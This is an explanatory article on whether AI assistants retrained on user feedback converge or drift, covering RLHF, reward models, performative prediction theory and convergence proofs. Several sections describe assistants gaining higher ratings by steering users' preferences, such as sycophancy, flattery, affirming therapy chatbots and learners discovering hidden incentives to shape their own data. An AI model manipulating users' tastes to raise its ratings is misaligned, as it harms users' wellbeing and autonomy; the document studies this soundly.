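# Do AI assistants retrained on user feedback converge or drift as users adapt to them?

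## What is the loop between an assistant and the people who rate it?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A company then trains it further to answer people's requests in conversation. Companies keep changing their assistants after release, guided partly by users' reactions. Meanwhile, users learn what the assistant is good for, ask it different questions, and grow used to its manner or tire of it, so their reactions change over time. The next version learns from the new reactions, and users then adapt to that version.

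The assistant and its users might settle into a state that further training doesn't change, or they might keep changing indefinitely. They might also settle somewhere narrow, where the assistant gives one sort of answer and its remaining users have come to want it. Researchers study such loops under the name *performative prediction*, the theory of learning when a deployed model changes the data it will later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it is about. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) counts chatbots and AI assistants among the systems the theory covers, along with election polls, credit scores and traffic estimates.

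### One update, step by step

Much of what outsiders know about a full update cycle comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing an over-agreeable version of ChatGPT that April. The cycle starts with people using the current version, where they can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and are sometimes asked to choose the better of two answers. Some companies train on these choices and others only use them to compare models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation after such a rating, for up to five years, and unlinks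 it from the user's ID before using it. *Deployment feedback* is the ratings, choices and other reactions that a company gathers from users after release and uses to train the next version.

No collection of thumbs can grade every answer the next version might write. The company therefore trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's judgements: it takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers that answer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

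P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. When a user reacts to a single answer with a thumb or an emoji, there is no second answer to compare, so the reward model estimates how likely an answer is to get that reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built at Meta that predicts heart emoji reactions.

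The assistant itself goes by the name *policy* in this setting, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible answer to a question a probability. During training the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Since the reward model is only an approximation, a policy that chases its scores too hard can end up exploiting its mistakes. Engineers guard against this with a penalty, so that training maximises

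average reward − τ × (distance from the reference policy)

The reference policy is typically the assistant before this stage. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two policies spread probability over answers. A larger τ keeps the new policy closer to the reference policy. In practice, OpenAI mixes several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them.

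Before releasing a new version, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks and has experienced staff talk to the candidate model. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage are compared with everyone else's. If the results look good, all users get the new version and the cycle begins again. Users' reactions are therefore used both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. A company that never trained on user ratings would still have a loop of sorts if it chose between candidates by how well users liked them.

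Companies repeat this loop at very different speeds. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, in about a year. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 generations of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. At the coding company Cursor, the cycle takes about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding model into reward signals, then retrains, tests and releases the model, sometimes several times a day.

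### Hired raters and real users

Training assistants on feedback from their users is a recent practice. The method was developed with hired raters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still credits professional workforces with the datasets behind the most popular models. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that about half of them lived in Southeast Asia and three quarters were under 35, but it found no such details for GPT-4 and later models. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process, in which annotators wrote a prompt and picked the better of two answers by set criteria. Meta collected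 their choices in weekly batches and trained successive versions of the model on them.

Hired raters follow rules written by someone else and very often judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Users know what they meant by their questions, but they apply whatever standard comes to mind and mostly give no feedback. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. *WildReward* (2026) examined users' follow-up messages in 10,000 samples from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative, and 1% were positive. Some of the complaints were unfair, such as those from people whose improper requests the model had rightly refused. Nie and colleagues use trained annotators as their main source of reward and users' reactions as a supplement, because the reactions stay noisy even after heavy filtering,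 while the company can control the quality of annotators' choices.

Users remain part of the loop even when a company hires raters. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT were typed by customers into an earlier version of it, and Meta's annotators judge replies in real users' conversations as well as in their own. If the assistant changes what people ask, their questions can carry that change into the next version even if they never rate a reply.

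### Four ways in which users adapt

*User adaptation* means any change that the model causes in what users ask, how they rate, what they prefer or whether they stay.

As users adapt to an assistant, their questions probably change first. Someone who finds that it writes a decent email to their landlord will soon ask for help with the whole dispute. OpenAI saw the opposite with GPT-3, the model that preceded InstructGPT. GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, so people seldom gave it any, and OpenAI had to pay contractors to write the first instruction-like prompts.

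People can also come to rate the same answer differently. A cook who gave a thumbs-up to any recipe that worked may, a few months later, give a thumbs-down to one without weights in grams. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that, now that some models "think" before answering, a user may take a very quick reply as a sign of low intelligence, even though everyone would like to wait less.

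A manager who reads bulleted summaries from an assistant every day may start wanting bullets from colleagues too. This change in preference is more fundamental than the cook's change in standard, because the manager now ranks answers differently, while the cook has only become stricter. If a person becomes stricter by the same amount about every answer, both scores in the Bradley-Terry formula fall equally and the predicted choice between two answers doesn't change. The new strictness therefore shows up in thumbs ratings but not in side-by-side choices, whereas a new preference shows up in both.

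Finally, dissatisfied users leave. When a user who wants brief answers keeps getting chatty ones and cancels the subscription, later feedback includes one fewer person who prefers brevity, even though nobody's preferences have changed. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. This is a correlation, so the bad answers may have driven people away, or people who were going to leave anyway may have been harder to please.

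### What the model changes and what the world changes

Users' behaviour also shifts for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Students ask for essay help in exam season, elections prompt political questions, and programmers switch to a rival product. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that performative prediction deliberately isolates one of the many causes of changing data, the effect of deploying the model. That effect can make a prediction come true or make it false. If a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, enough drivers may take it to cause congestion.

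Separating the model's effect on users from other causes requires knowing what users would have done if the company had kept the old version. An A/B test can estimate this for a short period, because it compares users of both versions over the same week. Meta's tests last seven days, which is long enough to measure a first reaction but too short for habits that take months to form. Over longer periods the causes are harder to separate, and Nie and colleagues say that the growth in engagement since launch is "not entirely attributable to model updates". The same difficulty appears with their reward models. One that they trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch of existing conversations, but 57.5% in the batch from late December, when guessing would have scored 50%. By then the chat model had changed and the product could generate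 images. Users may have changed as well. The instructions to annotators had stayed nearly the same, so they probably don't explain the drop, but the accuracy figures can't show how much each of the other changes contributed.

### The loop in one line

The simplest case in Hardt's analysis boils the loop down to a single number and a single rule. Take the warmth of an assistant's tone, on a scale where 0 is neutral and negative numbers are cold, and write x(t) for the warmth of version t. Users react to version t, their reactions favour a certain degree of warmth, and retraining gives exactly that degree to version t+1:

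x(t+1) = a + b·x(t)

Here a is the *stable signal*, the part of users' responses that does not depend on which version they have been using. The *feedback strength* b is how much each point of warmth in the current version changes the warmth users ask for in the next round's data. With b = 0.5, users of an assistant that is two points warm get used to warmth and ask for one point more than they otherwise would. With a negative b, they tire of it and ask for less. The table starts from a neutral assistant, x(0) = 0, and sets a = 1; the numbers are illustrative.

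| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 | b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 9.93 | −0.90 |
| Fixed point | 2.00 | −5.00 | 0.45 |

A *fixed point* is a value that the rule returns unchanged. Solving x = a + b·x gives x* = a / (1 − b), which exists unless b is exactly 1, in which case warmth simply climbs by a every round. The distance to the fixed point follows from the same rule:

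x(t) − x* = bᵗ · (x(0) − x*)

With b = 0.5, the distance from the fixed point halves each round and the loop *converges*. The rule is then a *contraction*: it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a constant factor each round. After ten rounds, a very cold first version and a gushing one would lead to nearly identical assistants. With b = 1.2, the distance grows by a fifth each round and the loop *diverges*. With b = −1.2, the loop *oscillates*, landing on alternate sides of the fixed point, and it also diverges because the swings widen. With b = −0.5, the swings would die out. The loop converges from any starting point only if b is strictly between −1 and 1.

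The column for 1.2 also has a fixed point, at −5, but only a loop that starts exactly there will stay there. So a fixed point can exist without retraining ever reaching it. Economists showed in the 1950s that if an outcome on a bounded scale responds to a public forecast without jumps, some forecast will come true even after it is published. In performative prediction, a model that retraining leaves unchanged is called *performatively stable*. It may not be *performatively optimal*, which means the best model once its own effect on the data is counted. In practice, tone can only get so warm, so a loop with b = 1.2 would presumably end up at that limit instead of diverging indefinitely.

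Changes in the outside world appear in the model as changes in a. If people want more warmth after a grim year and a rises from 1 to 1.5, the fixed point for b = 0.5 moves from 2 to 3, and the loop moves toward the new value. Hardt proves that the effect of a contracting loop's starting point fades even if the outside world keeps changing, although the loop may then have no single point at which to settle.

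### Recommender systems as the nearest precedent

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees, have run on this kind of loop for much longer than assistants. They learn from clicks, views and likes, and what they show people determines what those people can click on next. Han and colleagues cite them as the inspiration for training an assistant on heart emojis, since in both cases a company uses easily collected but noisy behaviour as a stand-in for what people want.

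But a recommender usually tunes itself to each user. Facebook's recommendation model, for example, has huge tables of entries for users and items, which training adjusts. An assistant's weights, the numbers that training changes, are mostly the same for everybody. A heart from someone who wanted comfort adjusts the same weights that will be used to answer a stranger's tax question. In terms of the one-line rule, a recommender has something like a separate x for each person, while an assistant has one x that changes with everyone's ratings. A recommender's loop would therefore probably leave different people in different places, while an assistant's loop would move all its users at once, including those who never rate a response.

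The contrast is not absolute. ChatGPT can use stored memories about a person to tailor later answers without retraining the model, and Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Cursor's model for particular organisations.

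## What counts as converging, and is the end point a good one?

With b = 0.5, the loop in the earlier table settled at a warmth of 2, and further retraining would leave it there, but that doesn't make 2 a good level of warmth. Judging an end point requires a measure of how well a model does once people have reacted to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, supplied one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two of its four authors, later wrote a survey with the same main title.

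### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's weights, or parameters, and z for one piece of data, such as a question together with the rating its answer got. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the probability of each possible z once a company has deployed the model θ. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a piece of data, so lower is better. *Performative risk* is a model's average loss on the data it brings about itself:

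PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because deploying a different assistant changes both the answers and the people who rate them. Retraining deals only with the answers. It takes the data from the last version as given and picks the model with the lowest loss on that data. It therefore stops at a *performatively stable* model, θ_PS, which satisfies

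θ_PS = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

A *performatively optimal* model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The definitions differ only in which users' data they use to judge a model. A stable assistant is the best one for the users it has shaped. To find the optimal one, a company would have to judge every candidate by the users that candidate would shape. If users reacted the same way to every model, D(θ) would never change and the two definitions would pick the same model.

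Stability is by far the easier of the two to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a company can collect reactions to its current version, fit the best model to them and see whether that model beats the current one. The same reactions don't show how people would respond after using a different assistant for a while. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and can't tell whether their ideas would hold up elsewhere.

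In this theory, "converging" means that both the model and the overall distribution of data stop changing. Individual users may still come, go and change their minds, as long as the mix stays the same. The basic theory also assumes that the distribution map has no memory, so a company would get the same data from a given version whenever it deployed it. That is a strong assumption for assistants, because someone who has spent a year with a chatty version will probably react to a terse one differently than a newcomer would.

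### An agreeable assistant, worked through

Suppose an assistant has a level of agreeableness θ, where 0 is neutral, and each user has a taste z for agreeableness. The average taste is 1 + εθ. People whom the assistant hasn't influenced have an average taste of 1, and each point of agreeableness in the deployed version raises the average by ε, the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. The loss is

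ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − zθ

Flipping the sign of the loss turns it into a rating, zθ − θ²/2. A user with taste z rates the assistant highest when θ equals z, and lower when it is blunter or more fawning than that.

When the company retrains on reactions to version θ(t), the average taste in the data is 1 + εθ(t), and the best fit is an assistant that matches it:

θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t)

This is the one-line rule from before, with a = 1 and b = ε. It stops at θ_PS = 1/(1 − ε).

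To find the optimum, put the average taste into the loss and let it vary with θ:

PR(θ) = θ²/2 − (1 + εθ)θ = (½ − ε)θ² − θ

If ε is below one half, this curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at θ_PO = 1/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the case ε = 0.25.

| Assistant | Agreeableness | Average taste once users adapt | Average rating from adapted users | Average rating had tastes stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
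| Fits the original taste | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Stable | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Optimal | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The optimal assistant has an agreeableness of 2, which is more than the 1.5 its adapted users want, yet they give it the highest average rating in the table. A perfectly satisfied user with a taste for agreement of z gives a rating of z²/2, so the highest possible rating is 0.5 from someone with a taste of 1 and 1.125 from someone with a taste of 1.5. An assistant can therefore earn higher ratings by strengthening people's taste for agreement, even if it overshoots that taste. With their original tastes, the same people would have rated it at 0, no better than a neutral assistant.

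Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a change in performative risk into *learning*, or fitting people as they are now, and *steering*, or moving them to where the loss is lower. If the company replaced the stable assistant with the optimal one, the average rating from its current users would first fall from 0.89 to 0.67, then climb to 1.00 as their taste rose from 1.33 to 1.5. Retraining fits only users' current taste, so it would never make this change.

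Now add z²/2 to the loss, which turns it into (θ − z)²/2, half the squared distance between the assistant and the user's taste. The path of retraining stays exactly the same. The new term doesn't contain θ, so on any given set of data it adds the same amount to every candidate's loss. The performative risk does change, to

PR(θ) = ((1 − ε)θ − 1)²/2 + a constant

as long as the spread of tastes around their average doesn't depend on the model. Its lowest point is 1/(1 − ε), the stable point. Strengthening people's tastes no longer helps, because a perfectly matched user now has a loss of 0 whatever their taste.

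The company could not use side-by-side choices to determine which of these two losses is right, because z²/2 shifts both answers' scores equally. Those choices fully determine where retraining goes, but not where the optimum is. Choosing between the losses means deciding whether a person who wants a lot of agreement and gets it is better off than a person who wants a little and gets that. Stability therefore means only that retraining no longer changes the assistant, and an assistant can be optimal on ratings because it has changed the raters.

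### How far apart the two end points can be

The two points must be close for some losses. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. In the agreeableness example, γ is 1 and L is the top of the agreeableness scale. If the scale ends at 2, the bound is 1 and the true distance is 0.67. If it ends at 10, the bound is 5, so we learn very little from it.

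As ε approaches one half, the optimum goes to infinity, and from one half upward the best-rated assistant is the most agreeable one that the scale allows. Retraining still converges in this example for any ε below 1. Miller and colleagues used a loss of the same form to show how bad the mismatch can be. In their version, users have no tastes of their own, so the average is εθ and the only stable point is 0. For any ε between one half and 1, retraining leads to that point, which has the highest performative risk. With a wide enough scale, the gap to the optimum can be arbitrarily large.

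If θ is agreeableness, though, this worst-rated assistant is the neutral one, whose users have not acquired a taste for flattery. Many people would prefer it to the best-rated one. A proof that retraining ends at a point that scores poorly on some loss is worrying only to the extent that the loss measures what people need.

Using squared distance as the loss doesn't always remove the reward for steering either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. Suppose it would land heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 77%, because the coin then lands heads 77% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the error because it makes the coin more lopsided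 and so easier to predict. Here the spread of outcomes does depend on the model. User feedback given as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also has two possible outcomes, so a model that predicts thumbs could score better because users had become more uniform.

Perdomo (2025) went further in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proving that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they cause. This holds however abruptly outcomes react to forecasts, provided that outcomes stay within fixed limits and the forecaster may randomise. For yes-or-no outcomes, these forecasts are also stable. The result covers forecasts that change the outcome but not the features used to make them. For an assistant, that would roughly mean that users change how they rate responses but not what they ask.

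Such forecasts can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, a coin's chance of heads is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the same as for guessing 50% on a fair coin. Forecasting 0% or 100% would make the coin land as forecast 99% of the time and cut the error to 0.01. Whether it is good to influence the outcome this way is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the forecast is about a person.

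### Which preferences count?

In the agreeableness table, adapted users rate the optimal assistant at 1 and users with their original tastes rate it at 0. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine which of these ratings an AI system should follow in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it might be easier for it to soothe her worries about health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content, but her earlier self might be horrified.

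Their formal model lets a person's reward function, the rule by which they evaluate what happens, change over time and in response to the AI. The total that the AI maximises is then

sum over all steps t of R_k(what happens at step t)

where R_k is the evaluation by the person as they are at time k. Somebody has to choose k. Setting k = t gives *real-time reward*, in which people judge each moment as they live it. With k = 0, the person as they were at the start judges everything (*initial reward*), and with k set to the last step, the person as they end up does (*final reward*).

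Real-time reward and final reward can both go wrong. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees counts as −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. Under real-time reward, converting Bob yields a positive total reward once the AI plans for more than two steps. Under final reward, it does so immediately, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts.

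Initial reward protects Bob as long as the company learned his preferences before he saw any of this material. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under initial reward is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They add that asking Bob again from time to time might not help, since he would restate the preference that the system had been maintaining. An assistant that follows initial reward can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one, so an assistant that served his initial wish would push him into a life he would then want to leave.

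Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives, most of which try to limit influence more directly.

| Objective | Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Judge each step by the preferences the person would have had then without the AI | Can still push the man into poetry; gives up on helping people to improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Use real-time reward, but leave preferences on the course they would have taken without the AI | In most of the examples, permits only doing nothing |
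| Myopic | Consider only the current step | Clickbait pays at once, and its cost in trust comes later |
| Privileged | Choose one reward function as the correct one | Someone must make the choice, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Act only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about finds the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing, as with Bob |

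The last rule, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, also excludes any policy if another permitted policy is better for some versions of the person and worse for none. In the agreeableness example, if a neutral assistant stands for doing nothing and the scale runs from 0 to 2, the rule permits any level from 1 to 1.5. This includes the stable assistant at 1.33 and excludes the "optimal" one at 2, which users of every reachable taste would rate below an assistant at 1.5. The rule works here because the tastes differ only in degree, whereas Bob's two selves want opposite things.

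Carroll and colleagues say that ordinary training on human choices resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. If the answer flatters them or hides a flaw, that has already affected their judgement. The comparison is loose, and Carroll and colleagues also list the same kind of training under myopic reward. Their examples are tiny and made up, and they assume that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences will change. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often any of them would fail in a product.

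Preferences that shift for other reasons are also hard to predict. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained several kinds of model on participants' moral judgements from repeated sessions. All of them made significantly more errors for participants whose responses were unstable.

Even at a single moment, a person's behaviour may be a poor guide to what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide rationally whether to engage with something but impulsively how long to stay. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep people talking longer by affirming whatever they feel, even if this delays their progress. Suppose the affirming style holds a user four times as long as the useful one. To get an engagement-maximising system to choose the useful style for them, the user must turn down the affirming one more than three times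 out of four, and give up whatever benefit it would have brought each time.

In Shirali's model, that effort is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the system shapes the others to suit its own objective. A signal that takes a little extra work, such as an extra click to say "I don't want this", greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look. The model assumes that the system infers users' strategies correctly and adapts to each user within a session, so it fits personalised products better than a single set of weights shared by everyone.

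### Whether training finds the incentive

Plain retraining, as defined above, doesn't account for the benefits of steering. But a training procedure can reward steering even if its designers didn't intend it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) was an early attempt to find out when this happens. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. An incentive for such a shift is "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

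Two small tests can show whether a learner has found the incentive to shape its own future. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more now but loses it a full point in the next round. A learner designed to maximize only its current score should defect, so cooperating is a sign that it has found the incentive.

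Ordinarily trained learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and the reward were unchanged. Learners that had made the sacrifice earlier were receiving its benefits when selection took place, so selection favoured them. Failure also occurred without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs.

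Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a simulated user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how well the top article suited them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so their finding is that population-based training increased it, and only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%.

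They tried to fix this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This reduced failures in the two small tests almost to the level of ordinary training, but it didn't work in the news simulation.

The study didn't involve assistants, but A/B testing gives companies a similar selection step. Each group of users rates the version it has been using, so the test comes closer to measuring performative risk than a retraining step does. A version could win because it made users fonder of its own style before the test ended.

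### When influence is the purpose

Some influence on preferences is what people want from an assistant. A good teacher changes what students enjoy and what they expect of themselves, and Carroll and colleagues note that for educational assistants and therapy chatbots, beneficial influence may be the main reason to build them. Krueger and colleagues give the simpler case of a system that warns drivers of a collision. If the warning works, drivers brake and the prediction turns out wrong, as intended. Krueger and colleagues also don't want to prevent people from changing their minds because of good arguments or evidence, so they distinguish removing an incentive to change preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. An assistant with an incentive to preserve preferences might work against a student who was outgrowing old tastes.

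The agreeableness example shows how hard it is to tell good influence from bad using ratings alone. If θ is instead the rigour a maths tutor demands and z is a student's taste for rigour, every number in the table stays the same. The "optimal" tutor demands more rigour than students like, and with their original tastes they would have rated it no higher than a tutor who demanded nothing. It gets the best ratings because its students have come to value rigour, which many parents would call good teaching. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that one can rewrite Bob's story so that the influence seems desirable, without changing the numbers.

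Students who have learned to love praise can rate a flattering tutor as highly as students who have learned to love proofs rate a good one. Telling the two tutors apart takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether students can solve harder problems a year later, or whether they can give reasons for changing their minds. Requiring the student's approval at every stage would often be too strict, because a beginner who hates correction could veto the lessons. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. But a teacher usually has some idea of where the student should end up, while a company that optimises ratings gets whichever influence raises them.

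## When does repeated retraining settle down?

An end point matters only if retraining reaches it. In the agreeableness example, retraining reaches it whenever ε is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that a similar limit on ε exists for a large class of models, assuming the company finds the exact best fit each round.

### The central theorem

The theorem rests on three assumptions: limited sensitivity, strong convexity and smoothness.

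*Sensitivity* limits the difference between the data that two versions bring about to at most ε times the distance between their parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference in data with the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a heap of earth, this would be the least work, in mass times distance carried, needed to turn one heap into the other. If every user's taste for agreement rises by a quarter of a point for each point added to the assistant's agreeableness, the whole distribution shifts by a quarter of a point per point added, and ε is 0.25.

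*Strong convexity* requires the loss, on any data, to curve upward at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. Without this condition, the loss could be nearly flat around its minimum, and a small change in the data could then move the best fit a long way.

*Smoothness* limits how much a change in the data can affect training. It requires that the slope of the loss, which training follows, change by at most L when a piece of data changes by one unit.

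If ε is below γ/L, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it geometrically from any starting point:

distance after t rounds ≤ (εL/γ)ᵗ × starting distance

In the agreeableness example γ and L are both 1, so the limit is 1 and the distance shrinks by a factor of ε each round. The closer ε is to the limit, the longer this takes, and the effect is large. When ε is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its starting value. The same reduction takes 66 rounds when ε is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99. At GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, 66 rounds would take 13 years. At Cursor's pace of one every five hours, they would take two weeks, provided that users finish reacting to each version within five hours.

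### Why retraining contracts

The proof takes two different versions, θ and φ, and compares the models that retraining produces from their data, G(θ) and G(φ).

1. G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, so on that data the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero.
2. Keep the model G(φ) but swap in θ's data. The data move by at most ε|θ − φ|, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most L. The average slope at G(φ) is therefore now at most εL|θ − φ|.
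3. Because the loss curves upward by at least γ, a point where the slope is s lies at most s/γ from the bottom. The bottom for θ's data is G(θ), so |G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εL/γ)|θ − φ|.

If εL/γ is below 1, retraining is therefore a contraction, as it was in the warmth example with b = 0.5, but this result holds for models with any number of parameters. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then has exactly one fixed point. Setting φ to that point, which retraining does not change, gives the formula for the distance after t rounds.

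The original theorem also assumed a limit on how fast the slope changes as the parameters change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter proof that doesn't need this assumption.

The earlier bound on the distance between the stable and the optimal model was 2Lε/γ, where L measures how much the loss itself, rather than its slope, can change with the data. The condition for convergence doesn't include L, so repeated retraining can settle quickly and reliably on a model far from the optimal one, as in Miller and colleagues' example.

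### Loops that break the conditions

For each assumption they dropped, Perdomo and colleagues constructed a loop that fails to converge. Without strong convexity, the loss can be linear in the model parameter θ, such as Lzθ with θ between −1 and 1. If the data sit at z = εθ and the current θ is even slightly above 0, then z is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Releasing that version makes z negative, which moves the lowest loss to θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between the two ends forever, however small ε is. If the sign of the loss were reversed, the model would instead move to whichever end was closer to the first version and stay there.

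A loss with a kink, where the slope jumps, breaks the smoothness assumption. In the paper's example, the best fit sits at the kink, which is at −1/z. If the data is at z = εθ, as before, retraining moves the model from θ = 2 to θ = −1/(2ε) and then back to 2. Weaker reactions make this swing wider, so with ε = 0.01 the model alternates between 2 and −50.

If the reaction to a forecast jumps, its sensitivity ε is not finite. Suppose, for example, that an event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no stable forecast exists. Even when ε is finite, the loop can diverge if ε is at or above γ/L, as it did in the warmth example with b = 1.2.

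These examples show that no weaker condition guarantees that every loop settles, but many individual loops settle even when ε exceeds the limit. Suppose that users want five more points of warmth for each point of added length, while the length they want never changes. Then ε is 5, five times the limit, but retraining gets the length right in the first round and the warmth in the second, and nothing changes after that.

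Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a model that predicts loan defaults. Applicants respond by adjusting three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. The theorem's condition held only at the smallest value tested, ε = 0.01, but retraining also converged within a few rounds at other small values. It diverged at large ones.

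### Releasing after every step or after many

Refitting a model to minimize the loss exactly in every round takes a lot of computation, and training normally reduces the loss in small steps. In the simplest variant, the company takes one step on the current data, releases the result and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee that this converges only under a stricter limit, which approaches γ/(γ + L) as the steps get smaller. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) raised the limit to γ/L and showed that beyond it no choice of step sizes guarantees convergence for every loop.

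At a distance r from the stable model, the slope on the stable model's own data is at least γr. The company has to use its current data instead, which changes the slope by at most εLr. If εL is less than γ, this change is smaller than the slope, so a step never points away from the stable model.

A step can even use a single user's reaction. *Greedy deployment* releases a new model after each reaction, whereas *lazy deployment* takes many steps between releases. Both converge if ε is below γ/L. To bring the average squared distance from the stable model down to δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ reactions and as many releases. Lazy deployment needs only about 1/√δ releases, but about 1/δ^1.5 reactions, if the number of reactions collected before the kth release grows in proportion to k². Ignoring constants, for δ = 0.0001 greedy deployment needs 10,000 releases and 10,000 reactions,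 while lazy deployment needs 100 releases and a million reactions.

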